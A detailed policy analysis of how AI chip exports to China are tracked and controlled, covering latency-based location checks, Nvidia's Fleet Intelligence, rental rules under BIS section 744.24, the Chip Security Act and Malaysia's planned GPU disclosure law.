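Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. In an example from IAPS, a message from Moscow to New York might go through St. Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, covering 11,050 km instead of the direct distance of about 7,500 km. Congestion and agreements between network companies also affect how long a message takes. In the institute's data, a round trip from Seoul to Shanghai took about as long as one from Seoul to Bratislava, which is nine times as far away.

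*Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016) cites research that puts the extra delay at the edge of the network at about 5 milliseconds. If the round-trip time includes all of that delay, it adds 500 km to a distance calculated at the speed of light in fiber.

IAPS illustrates the effect with real timings to a server in Osaka. A signal from a data center in Tokyo took 4.665 milliseconds one way. At fiber speed, that would put a chip there within 933 km of Osaka, too close to be in China, so it would pass the registry's check. A signal from Shanghai took 24.24 milliseconds, which allows up to 4,848 km, more than three times the true distance, so a chip there would be queried.

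The result depends on the assumed signal speed, however. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit for the Tokyo chip grows to about 1,400 km, just enough to include Shanghai, so the chip no longer passes the test. The institute expects many honestly placed chips, perhaps more than half, to fail this stricter calculation. Placing a server in Tokyo would be a better solution, because a shorter true distance leaves less room for error.

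Published measurements support this. Alpay and Alpay rented GPUs and timed signals between these GPUs and public measurement servers around the world. They then tested the timings against the advertised location and 11 false ones.

| Rented GPU | Servers used | Smallest distance limit | False locations ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 168 | 79 km | 11 of 11 |
| V100 | 167 | 298 km | 11 of 11 |
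| GPU in Sofia | 30 | 3,168 km | 9 of 11 |

The combined timings placed the B200 within 44 km of its advertised data center and the V100 within 270 km. The measurement from Sofia used fewer servers and a type of signal that networks often treat as low priority, and it couldn't rule out Reykjavik, about 3,700 km away. One server in the B200 trial gave a physically impossible time because its recorded position was wrong, so the registry would need to check its servers as well as its chips. The trials covered only three machines, and false locations such as Sydney and Tokyo are much easier to rule out than a neighboring country.

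*Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (2019) reports an earlier trial on ordinary internet servers, with about 200 tests, half of them using true locations and half using false ones. Three measuring servers surrounded each claimed location. The system accepted none of the false claims and rejected 2.4% of the true ones. Because the trial included only about 100 false claims, the real rate of wrong acceptances could still be as high as 3%. A registry that wrongly questioned 2.4% of its data centers would need a quick way to clear them.

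Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from the research center CSET that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell which side of the strait between Malaysia and Singapore a chip is on or to confirm a street address.

Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. IAPS thinks several dozen servers would cover the world and that the whole system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald put the firmware at under $1 million and the servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even $12.5 million would buy only about 300 AI chips at $40,000 each.

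Delay checks and a registry are more useful together. With delay checks alone, a regulator can check only whether a chip that replies is outside the forbidden countries. A registry also lets the regulator check whether the chip is in the region where its owner registered it, and see which chips should have replied but didn't.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already runs a service that does part of this. NVIDIA (2026) describes Fleet Intelligence, generally available since May 2026, as a tool for data center operators to track their processors. The operator installs a small program on each server, and the program sends readings to Nvidia's cloud service. The operator then sees a list of its chips by site, with their temperature, power use, workload, faults and firmware.

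The service can also estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*, which carries a Reuters report, describes the feature as able to indicate which country a chip is in and about as accurate as other internet-based services. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the service works on Hopper chips, including the H100, and on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but only the newer two generations support attestation. Fleet Intelligence can therefore inventory H100s, the most familiar AI chips on the secondhand market, but cannot cryptographically check their identity.

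The service was optional at first, and Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought it unlikely to do much against smuggling because an operator could decline to install it. By early November 2026, Nvidia was requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enroll if they wanted to become official partners, a status that brings preferred access to its chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

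On November 30 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, cloud companies that specialize in AI computing, to use the tool. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that these companies will use it to verify their chips' identity and location for Commerce Department audits, and that Nvidia will check customers' sites after delivery. Nvidia gave no start date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that it announced no penalty for companies that refuse.

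Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 processors, which is at most a few percent of the world's AI chips and about as many as Megaspeed alone is reported to have imported. The number also doesn't show which processors they are. If most belong to well-run companies that wanted the software anyway, Nvidia has so far learned little about diversion from the service.

Sources disagree about what Nvidia can see. Jacobs writes that the company can tell if its chips appear in a forbidden region, whereas Tom's Hardware reports that it doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer. Nvidia's service lists chips by the operator that installed the software, and the company's description of it doesn't cover the operator's beneficial owner or a later sale, so the service falls short of a registry of owners. Proposals for a private registry leave open how to get owners to report without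 a law that requires it. The service shows that a chipmaker can get at least some of them to report by making it a condition of supply.

### Security and privacy objections

The Chinese government suspects that tracking features could give the United States a way into Chinese computers. PC Gamer reports that in 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained backdoors, which are hidden ways around normal security. According to TRT World, the regulator raised the same concern about location checks. Nvidia denies that its chips have backdoors or "kill switches" that could disable them remotely.

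A delay check shows the server which chip replied and how long it took, while the data that the chip is processing stays where it is. Nvidia has published the code of the program that customers install, so they can see what it collects. The program can't switch a chip off. Customers can't inspect the cloud service that receives the readings in the same way, so they still have to trust Nvidia with that data.

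The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an American group that opposes a bill in Congress to require location checks, has a related worry. It points out that the same chips run in American and allied government systems, so an attacker who found a flaw in the tracking feature could learn where those chips are or, if they also had a kill switch, turn them off. The center cites the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in access for law enforcement. A researcher found a serious flaw in the access mechanism a year later, and the device was never widely adopted.

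The comparison with Clipper fits a kill switch much better than a delay check. Clipper gave officials a way to read private messages, so a flaw in it exposed those messages. A flaw in a delay check would expose a chip's identity and rough position, which is less serious but still a problem for a military data center. Sensitive sites could be allowed to use physical inspections instead, or the checks could record only the country or region. Scher and Thiergart consider it an advantage of remote checks that they may reveal no more than that.

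Foreign buyers may still worry that tracking would go beyond location. The Senate version of the bill would have officials study ways to change how illicitly acquired chips work, so the fear of a future kill switch has some basis. If buyers lost trust in American chips, some might turn to Huawei, although it can't yet supply many of them. A private registry that promised never to disable a chip and let outsiders examine its software could more easily reassure buyers than one run by BIS.

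The chip industry has also objected to the burden of tracking. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and the technology lobby group TechNet asked Congress for a full feasibility review before requiring any tracking, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. That objection has weakened since Nvidia decided to impose a tracking tool on some of its customers, although a company can drop or adjust its policy much more easily than Congress can change a law.

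The center's most useful objection is that a chip's location doesn't show who owns it. A chip in Singapore might belong to Google or to a Chinese shell company, and the signal delay would be the same. This is a good argument against relying on location alone, and the main reason to record owners as well as locations.

### What the checks would have shown in known kinds of smuggling

In the Texas case, smugglers allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company. New labels might get a shipment past a customs officer, but the registry would still list each chip under the company that bought it. Once the deadline for a first reply had passed, the registry would have shown that hundreds of one buyer's chips hadn't replied, and a request to return a few of them would probably have revealed whether the buyer still had them. By then the chips might have been in China for months, so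 the registry wouldn't have stopped the first shipment, but it would have helped investigators find the seller and might have stopped a second shipment.

Attestation would also make inspections more reliable. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that the defendants showed inspectors nonworking replicas of servers that had already gone to China. Such replicas couldn't have signed a random number. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend that inspectors confirm the equipment is running and use attestation as the final check.

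Shell buyers are companies that exist mainly to hide who is buying. If a shell buyer sends its chips on to China, the registry would receive no signal from them, as in the Texas case. The registry might also reveal the problem earlier, because it would list a new company with no data center as the owner of thousands of chips. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors say the intermediary bought far more servers than it could have used. Comparing each owner's registered purchases with the space and electricity at its declared sites could have revealed this while the orders were still coming in.

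Physical checks can't detect a shell company that installs its chips where it promised but runs them for a hidden Chinese parent. Every chip would be present, sign correctly and reply within a few milliseconds, so the entry would pass every physical check even though it listed the wrong beneficial owner. To find the parent, somebody has to examine company filings, bank records and directors. Avellar and Grunewald rate such customer checks as only moderately effective, and suited to screening buyers before a sale rather than monitoring them afterward.

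A checked registry would add the most in cases of resale through a third country. A Malaysian company might buy chips lawfully, use them for a year and then sell them to a trader who ships them to China. The export license, if the sale needed one, would still look correct. But chips that had replied from Kuala Lumpur in 5 milliseconds every day would stop replying or reply much more slowly. IAPS cautions that a change in the network can also alter the delay, so the registry would have to ask the owner for an explanation. If the owner had sold the chips, it would have to name the buyer, and the registry could then ask the buyer the same question. The trail would end at the first company that refused to answer or no longer existed, and a private registry would have no power to pursue it further.

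## Chips that are rented instead of shipped

A Chinese company that rents AI chips in Malaysia doesn't import anything. The chips stay in the same racks and belong to the same owner, and only the user changes. Customs officers have no shipment to stop, and the rental wouldn't show up in a registry of owners or in an audit that checks whether the chips are still there.

Until November 2026, most such rentals were also legal. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, notes that this was true even when the chips were in data centers inside the United States.

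### How much computing power Chinese companies rent

In October 2026 the Institute for Progress estimated that data centers abroad would supply about 24% of China's AI compute by the end of the year and 31% a year later, according to iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026). Three quarters of those data centers are in Southeast Asia. In ServerNews's account of the same estimate, Chinese companies rent the equivalent of about 1 million H100s out of a total of 4.6 million, and would rent 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

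IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* gives a higher figure, with rented chips adding at least 60% to China's compute in 2026. The institute's 24% share is equivalent to adding only about a third. Both numbers are uncertain because cloud providers rarely name their customers and Chinese companies disclose very little. The supply of chips for rent is large, however. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were available for commercial rental.

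The Malaysian state of Johor, across the strait from Singapore, is a center of this business. Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of its data center capacity, according to an S&P Global report cited by The Korea Times. Caixin (2026) puts the capacity in operation at 2,632 megawatts, with 0.7% of the rentable space vacant. If the 65% applies to all of that capacity, Chinese tenants hold about 1,700 megawatts, compared with 946 megawatts for Colossus 2. Not all of that power goes to AI chips, since data centers in Malaysia also run social media and e-commerce services, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026).

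Chinese developers use the region both to train models and to run them. TechSpot, citing the Financial Times, reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Singapore and Malaysia. People in the industry told the Chinese magazine Caijing (2026) that many companies train abroad, where they can get the best chips, and run the finished models at home, which takes less computing power. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, alleged that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had trained a model on Nvidia's GB300 chips in Thailand.

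Tan describes two deals whose size is known. INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, did financial and scientific AI work on about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center. Tencent signed a $1.2 billion contract with a Japanese cloud provider for 15,000 Blackwell B200s. A Japanese company can normally import B200s without a license, so a rule aimed at risky destinations would not have covered the larger deal.

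### The data center rule, step by step

According to IAPS, BIS took the view in advisory opinions going back to 2009 that its powers did not cover cloud services. Section 744.24 of the export regulations, in force since November 19, 2026, therefore regulates the chips a cloud provider needs. An exporter needs a license if it knows the chips are going to a foreign data center that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to or for a restricted-country company.

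The number of chips this allows depends on the model. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832. Nvidia advertises about 9,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second for the newer B200 with the sparsity shortcut. TPP is based on the speed without that shortcut, which is half as high, so the B200's TPP is 4,500 × 8 = 36,000.

- H100: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips
- B200: 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 chips, or about 42 servers of eight

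Tencent's 15,000 B200s total 540 million TPP, 45 times the limit. If INF Tech's chips were B200s, they totaled about seven times the limit. Tan considers 2,300 Blackwell chips enough to fine-tune a leading model but far too few to train a new one, so BIS's limit is well below the cluster size that worries it most. A limit that low may still catch some customers who split their work between data centers.

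TPP measures speed, so the limit doesn't depend on how long a rental lasts. A company that rents 700 H100s for a year stays below it despite using about 6.1 million chip-hours, while one that rents 7,000 for a day goes far above it with 168,000. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, by Egan and Heim (2023), proposed a threshold based on the total number of operations instead, under which the year-long rental would count as larger. The BIS measure is easier to apply before a rental begins, when nobody knows how long the customer will stay.

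BIS counts chips in "linked data centers" together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading one customer's chips over several connected buildings. Linked data centers are separate sites that a network joins into a single pool. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that this includes sites that share resources, balance work or copy data as a unified whole. If a provider linked 400 H100s in Johor with 400 in Singapore and rented them all to Alibaba, it would need a license. Alibaba could still rent 700 from each of five unconnected providers without any provider exceeding the limit.

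The words "to or for" extend the rule to intermediaries. Holland & Knight report that BIS applies it to a customer from an unrestricted country if the customer trains models for a company from a restricted country, helps train them, or provides models to such a company. The rule might therefore cover a Singaporean developer that rents 1,000 H100s in Johor and supplies its model to a Chinese bank, although no Chinese company uses the chips directly. The exporter would have to know about its customer's customers, two or three contracts away from its sale.

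A restricted-country company can also trigger the older license requirement if it uses more than half of a data center's computing power, even if the data center is small. Suppose a Malaysian operator has 500 H100s and rents 300 to a Chinese company. The rental is below the new limit, but under BIS's reading the older requirement applies because the Chinese company is the main user. Applications under the new rule get case-by-case review, whereas those under the older requirement normally face a presumption of denial. In Johor, where Chinese tenants lease much of the capacity, the older requirement may matter more than the new rule.

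### After the chips arrive

Most export checks end at delivery, but section 744.24 also covers a later change of use, according to National Law Review. Suppose a data center in Malaysia bought 5,000 H100s in 2025 for local customers and agrees in March 2027 to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. No chip moves, but BIS treats the new use as a transfer that requires its authorization. Katten adds that the requirement applies even if the current owner had no part in the original shipment. A supplier that ships without a license must warn the recipient of this requirement in writing.

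BIS makes suppliers obtain records of a data center's know-your-customer checks, which in effect asks chip sellers to inspect the work of cloud providers. A seller has some leverage because it can refuse to deliver, but it loses most of that leverage once the customer has all the chips it wants.

Data centers that were already renting more than the limit to a restricted-country company have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. BIS's backlog makes that deadline tight. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), BIS has not settled what happens to a data center that applies but gets no answer in time. Operators that carry on without a license face "future export restrictions", which are a serious threat only to companies that are still expanding.

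BIS exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content based on information such as a user's past behavior. A Chinese shopping site could use a large cluster in Singapore to decide which shoes to show each visitor, provided the supplier files details of the customer, the computing power and the checks it made. The exemption does not cover a system that writes the product descriptions, because that generates new content. Katten also found that the rule contradicts itself. Its introduction gives operators serving recommender systems only 90 days before they need a license, but its binding text exempts them.

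The rule may already be having some effects. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a Reuters report that the developer Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) has delayed releases because it has fewer advanced chips to use, and a Bloomberg report of spare computing capacity in the region. These effects are hard to attribute to the rule alone, because BIS had been investigating these rentals since the summer, according to Caijing, and the Megaspeed scandal gave providers another reason to be careful.

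### The chip is regulated and the rental is not

Section 744.24 applies only when someone exports, reexports or transfers a chip. An American cloud company that buys chips for a data center in Virginia exports nothing, so BIS has no sale to license when a Chinese company rents them. Tan warned in May that closing off only foreign data centers would encourage Chinese companies to consider renting chips in the United States. They have probably preferred foreign data centers so far because US agencies can collect intelligence more easily inside the United States.

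The requirement for chips already abroad may also be open to challenge. BIS has to describe a new rental contract as a transfer of the chip, although the chip has the same owner and has not moved. The definition of an in-country transfer includes a change in use, which helps BIS. But an operator could argue that it has supplied the new customer only with a service, and cite BIS's own opinions since 2009.

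The Remote Access Security Act would remove that difficulty by amending the Export Control Reform Act to give BIS authority over remote access. BIS could then require a license for the rental, wherever the data center was, and impose civil and criminal penalties on the cloud provider. The act itself would not ban any rentals, since BIS would first have to write the rules. Tan thinks that even if BIS never used this power, the threat of it could be useful in negotiations with China.

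The House of Representatives passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, Caijing reports, and in August it was still with the Senate, where a 2024 version had stalled. Bills lapse if they do not pass by the end of a Congress, and National Law Review's *Beltway Buzz, December 4, 2026* (2026) reports that the current Congress has begun its final three weeks of work. Lawmakers have also circulated chip provisions to attach to the annual defense bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that one provision, from the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban China's remote access to the most advanced chips. That would leave BIS much less discretion than the Remote Access Security Act would.

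There are reasonable arguments for allowing rentals. A cloud provider can cut off a customer in Johor at any time, while the US has no control over a chip once it has been shipped to Shenzhen. Egan and Heim therefore argued for monitoring the largest customers rather than imposing a blanket ban. Tan adds that rentals may let US intelligence agencies observe Chinese AI development, and that China could retaliate against a ban by restricting rare earths, as it did when BIS extended its controls to subsidiaries in 2025.

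Cutting off a customer is much more effective at stopping it from running a model than from training one. After three months of training, the customer has a finished model, a file it can copy to China. The November rule removed the AI Diffusion Rule's control on exporting model weights, so cutting off the customer is most useful before the training run ends. The provider would need to know who the customer was by then.

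### What a registry of rentals would need

A registry could try to supply that knowledge by recording users as well as owners. Under Jones's proposal, cloud providers would post each rental to the customer's account. For the registry to be useful, providers would have to report the customer's verified identity and beneficial owner, the number and type of chips, the location, the start and end dates, and whether the customer may resell the computing power.

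The amount of computing a customer rents is easy to measure because providers already charge by the chip-hour. Heim and Egan note in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* that providers can use their normal billing to measure and limit each customer's use. The bill also shows the most computing a customer could have done. A customer that rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days pays for 720,000 chip-hours. At the H100's full 16-bit speed, that is about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, though a real training run would achieve considerably fewer.

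Identifying customers is harder. CNAS (2026) says that American cloud providers have no binding duty to verify their customers or report them to the government, although they probably collect some information about the largest ones. Egan and Heim propose adapting the know-your-customer system that banks use. Providers would check customers above a compute threshold, keep records and report any customers who matched a high-risk profile. The government would adjust the threshold as training became more efficient. Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* notes that both the Biden and Trump administrations have proposed customer checks for the cloud.

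Long contracts would be simple to record. Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new computing power for five to seven years, so one entry could describe a large cluster for most of its useful life. But if customers rented all 9 million H100-equivalents in King's estimate by the hour, a registry with one entry per chip per hour would receive 216 million entries a day.

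Providers could send monthly totals instead, but a total doesn't show the size of the cluster. Renting 720 chips for 30 days uses as many chip-hours as renting 21,600 for one day. The registry would need to record both the total and the largest number of chips a customer used at once. It would probably also exempt small customers, which would encourage larger ones to open many small accounts. Tan mentions that customers can hide behind shell companies, disguise their internet addresses and divide a training run among several clusters.

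Resellers complicate the record further. Suppose a Malaysian provider rents 2,000 H100s to a broker in Singapore, which rents them to four companies, one of them a front for a Chinese developer. The provider may know only the broker. If both the provider and the broker report, the registry has to match their entries to the same chips, or it will count 4,000. If only the provider reports, the record ends at the broker, which appears to be a very large AI developer. That might at least prompt someone to ask what the broker does with the chips. Katten advises data centers to write audit rights and bans on restricted-country use and resale into their contracts, which would give the provider grounds to ask and to suspend a broker that refused to answer.

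A shared registry could close a gap in section 744.24 by adding up each customer's rentals. If Alibaba rented 700 H100s from each of five unconnected providers, each provider would see only 700, but the registry would show 3,500. Egan and Heim also wanted providers to share information for this reason, and asked the US government to explain how they could share it without breaking antitrust law. A neutral body that kept each provider's records secret from competitors might ease the antitrust problem.

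Getting providers to join would be difficult. Chinese customers are a large part of the business in Johor, and a provider that named them in a shared database could lose them to one that didn't. As with ownership, Nvidia or a government would probably have to make providers report. The Korea Times reports that Nvidia said in late November it would apply the new remote access rules worldwide. That might eventually produce the same customer records without a registry.

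### What the computing was for

BIS and a registry would both count chips and customers. A bill for 1,000 H100s for a month is the same whether the customer trained a model to find software flaws or to recommend videos. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reasonably argues that the US government can't know how China uses rented compute without customer checks, but those checks would establish only who rented the chips and how many. That would narrow down the possible uses without identifying the actual one.

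Section 744.24 nevertheless makes the license requirement depend on use in two cases. A Chinese customer's cluster is exempt if it runs only a recommender system, and a Singaporean customer's cluster may need a license if it trains models for a Chinese company. Cloud providers generally say they do not monitor what their customers run, partly to protect privacy, though Tan says they technically could. Katten recommends asking customers to state their intended use in writing. If the provider discovered that a statement was false, it would have a reason to end the contract.

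The customer's own staff can hide even more. CSIS's *Beyond the Matrix* cites a 2025 Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had carried hard drives full of training data into Malaysian data centers and trained AI models there on restricted chips. An accurate rental entry would have listed the customer's name, the number of chips and the dates, but not the data on the drives or the models trained on it.

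## The ownership records that export law is creating

Export law has started to produce records of who has which AI chips, though nobody has built the registry that Jones proposed. Since November 2026, sellers have had to send BIS monthly reports on some deliveries to Southeast Asia and Brazil. Congress is close to passing a bill whose published versions would let the Commerce Department keep a record of AI chips sent abroad. Malaysia plans to make its data centers declare how many AI chips they import.

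### Monthly reports on American-owned data centers

In the five countries that the November rule singled out, American-owned recipients need no license as long as the seller files monthly reports under section 743.10 of the export regulations. Each report is due on the first business day of the following month, so reports on November's deliveries were due on December 1. According to National Law Review, a report must give:

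- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents;
- the ultimate destination and any additional end users;
- the product's name, its exact category on the control list, and its SKU, which is the seller's code for that model;
- its TPP;
- the quantity and the date.

Jones's registry would record much the same information at a chip's first sale, but would also identify the individual chip. National Law Review's list does not include serial numbers, and every unit of a model normally has the same SKU.

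Suppose an American company takes delivery of 1,000 H100s in Johor. The report would describe them in a single line, with a TPP of 15,832 and a quantity of 1,000. If customs officers later found an H100 in Hong Kong, BIS couldn't tell from that line whether it was one of the thousand. The seller might have the serial numbers, but BIS would have to guess which seller to ask. Audits would also be weaker, because an inspector could count the chips but couldn't ask to see particular ones. An owner who was missing some could borrow replacements from another building.

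BIS can multiply the TPP figure by the quantity to get a total of 15.8 million, which is above the 12 million limit in the rule on rented compute. It would then know that this data center was large enough to need a license if it rented all its chips to a Chinese company.

Transfers and resales within the five countries should also create records. If the American company moved 400 of its H100s to its own data center in Singapore, that would be a reexport requiring a new report. If it sold them to a Malaysian company instead, it would need a license. The Business Times' *The opportunity for Singapore in tighter export controls* confirms that Singaporean buyers now need a US license to resell chips, even locally. But section 743.10 covers chip transactions, so nobody has to file a report when a chip burns out or when a Chinese investor buys the whole company. After a few years, BIS could count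 the chips each company had received, but not how many it still had.

Local companies in the five countries have to reveal more than American ones, because BIS wants to know who will use the chips before it grants a license. The Business Times notes that buyers may not have this information readily available. It adds that several suppliers, including Nvidia, have reportedly reduced or paused shipments to Singapore while they study the rule, although Singapore's government says those reports are unconfirmed. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that data centers' existing contracts may not entitle them to the customer details they now need.

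From the license applications and the monthly reports, BIS should learn of almost every lawful new delivery to the five countries. It will learn much less about deliveries to Germany or Japan, where an ordinary sale requires neither.

### What the Chip Security Act would add

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, could fill that gap. As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) would give Commerce 180 days to require location verification on every controlled AI chip before its export, reexport or transfer within a foreign country. License holders would also have to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or showed signs of tampering.

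Section 4(c) is the part closest to a registry. It would let the Secretary of Commerce verify an exported chip's ownership and location, keep a record of each chip's location and current end user, and make license holders supply the information. The secretary would have to require location verification, but the powers in section 4(c) are all optional, so the secretary could decide not to keep any record.

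The record would also list end users, but the bill doesn't require it to name owners. In export law, the end user is normally the company abroad that receives and uses the goods, so a rented chip would probably appear under the cloud provider's name. A shell company that ran its own chips would be listed as their end user, and its hidden parent would be revealed only if the secretary used the separate power to verify ownership.

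House lawmakers have since relaxed the bill's requirements for chips and widened the group of companies that might have to supply data. The table compares the original bill with two later texts. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) is a redraft from July 2025. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) is a version that Representative Bill Huizenga offered for the annual defense bill in June 2026.

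| | May 2025 | July 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for requiring checks | 180 days | One year | One year |
| What counts as a check | Location verification | Location verification, on-site audits or company certifications | Any reliable check for diversion, including audits and company certifications |
| Reports of suspected diversion | Mandatory for license holders | Mandatory for license holders | Commerce may require reports when a check fails |
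| Record of location and end user | Optional for Commerce | Optional for Commerce | Optional for Commerce |
| Who can be made to supply data for it | License holders | License holders | Anyone from the chip's designer to its distributor |

Under the June 2026 text, an American company that operates, repairs and disposes of its own chips could satisfy the requirement by periodically certifying that it still had them all. Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. It could also, after giving Congress 30 days' notice, waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and certain other conditions applied. Both House texts state that the bill doesn't direct Commerce to require kill switches, and the July redraft dropped a planned study of ways to alter how stolen chips function.

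These changes address much of the industry's main complaint. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), issued in March, objected to mandates for untested and possibly infeasible on-chip mechanisms. That objection applies more to the original bill than to the June text, which could be satisfied by an inspector checking chips against a list.

The change in who supplies the data matters more for an ownership record. If a sale to a German company needed no license, the original bill might not have required anyone to provide information about it. Under the June text, Commerce could ask Nvidia, the server maker, the distributor or the company guarding the building. But the requirement covers chips "being exported", reexported or transferred, so an H100 that has been in Frankfurt since 2024 would probably enter the record only when it changed hands.

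On March 26, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the bill by 42 votes to 0, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that this version would cost $12 million through 2031. That is roughly $2 million a year, less than 2% of what BIS now spends on enforcement. This sum would pay for writing rules and a modest database, but not for many inspections abroad, so the office probably assumed that Commerce would make little use of its optional powers.

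### The defense bill

The Chip Security Act's best chance of becoming law is as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its version on July 22 by 219 votes to 206, a week after the Senate failed to open debate. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that Senate negotiators meanwhile planned to add three chip bills through an amendment. Support grew in November after the scandal over Jensen Huang and Megaspeed. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) quotes Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House in January, promising to work to keep the chip provisions in the bill.

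The other two bills would restrict sales but would not create a general record of chip owners. Besides restricting remote access, the AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines and would have US officials negotiate with allies before imposing controls on foreign equipment makers.

On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the banking committee, gave the last approval needed to attach all three bills to the final defense package. Eastland reports in Bloomberg that House and Senate leaders had already agreed and that the bills had undergone "minimal changes", according to people familiar with the talks. The negotiators had not released the final text, so it is unconfirmed whether Commerce could still keep a record of chips and their end users.

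It probably would, since the power appears in the original bill and in both House texts, and it grew between July 2025 and June 2026. Eastland also describes the agreed version as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which resembles the choice of checks in the June text. However, that description covers only what Commerce must do, and the record is optional. Negotiators could have cut the record by deleting a few lines, and their colleagues might still call that a minimal change.

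Both chambers still have to pass the package, and the president has to sign it. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, but the chip provisions are less certain to survive than the bill itself. In 2025, Nvidia led a lobbying campaign, with White House support, that got a different chip measure removed from the package. This time the administration has helped with drafting, though The Korea Times reported in November that it had not endorsed the bills.

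If the president signed the bill at the end of December and the June text's deadlines still applied, Commerce would report its plans to Congress in late July 2027 and issue a final rule by the end of that year. Until then, the section 743.10 reports and license files will be the main US record of where new chips go.

### Malaysia's planned disclosure rule

Malaysia regulates chips leaving the country more closely than chips coming in. Since July 2025 it has required a permit for the export, transshipment or transit of high-performance AI chips of US origin. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reports that importers need no license and that data centers don't have to disclose their end users. Nvidia asks its cloud partners there for some customer information and limits their Chinese business to 49%, so it may know more than the Malaysian government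 about who uses these data centers.

On November 12, 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced that a new law would make data centers disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) adds that the government wants to know who operates the data centers, where they are and which large cloud companies are behind them. Johari didn't specify whether data centers would have to report GPU models or serial numbers, or whether officials would inspect the sites.

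The declaration will cover only GPUs subject to US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The ministry also intends to collect information on customers. Operators may struggle to provide it because many have signed confidentiality agreements. A company that rents out only floor space and power may also not know who uses the machines. The government expects to introduce the bill in 2027.

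Electricity figures could expose some false counts. A data center with 8,000 H100s has about 1,000 servers, which need roughly 10 megawatts at full load. If a data center declared that many chips but never used more than 3 megawatts, officials would have a reason to visit. But they couldn't calculate the number of chips from electricity use, because newer chips use different amounts of power and idle chips use little.

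A count made at import would also not show whether the chips stayed in the country. Johari said that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centers, brought in GPUs and later re-exported them. To detect this, officials would need to count the chips again and compare the result with the export permits.

Malaysia doesn't yet have a first count of the chips it imports. On December 1, Johari told Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," and said he had asked the United States for a list of buyers. The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that officials want the list so they can create records in a public registry and check whether equipment later leaves the country. BIS's new reports and license files will gradually become such a list, but Malaysian customs officers can use it only if BIS shares it.

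Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the government tracks exactly how the country's data centers deploy advanced chips, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales, but only about 1% of the chips were in use there, because most went straight to other countries. A record based on billing addresses would therefore place many chips in Singapore that had never been there. Reports under Section 743.10 avoid this mistake because they list the ultimate destination.

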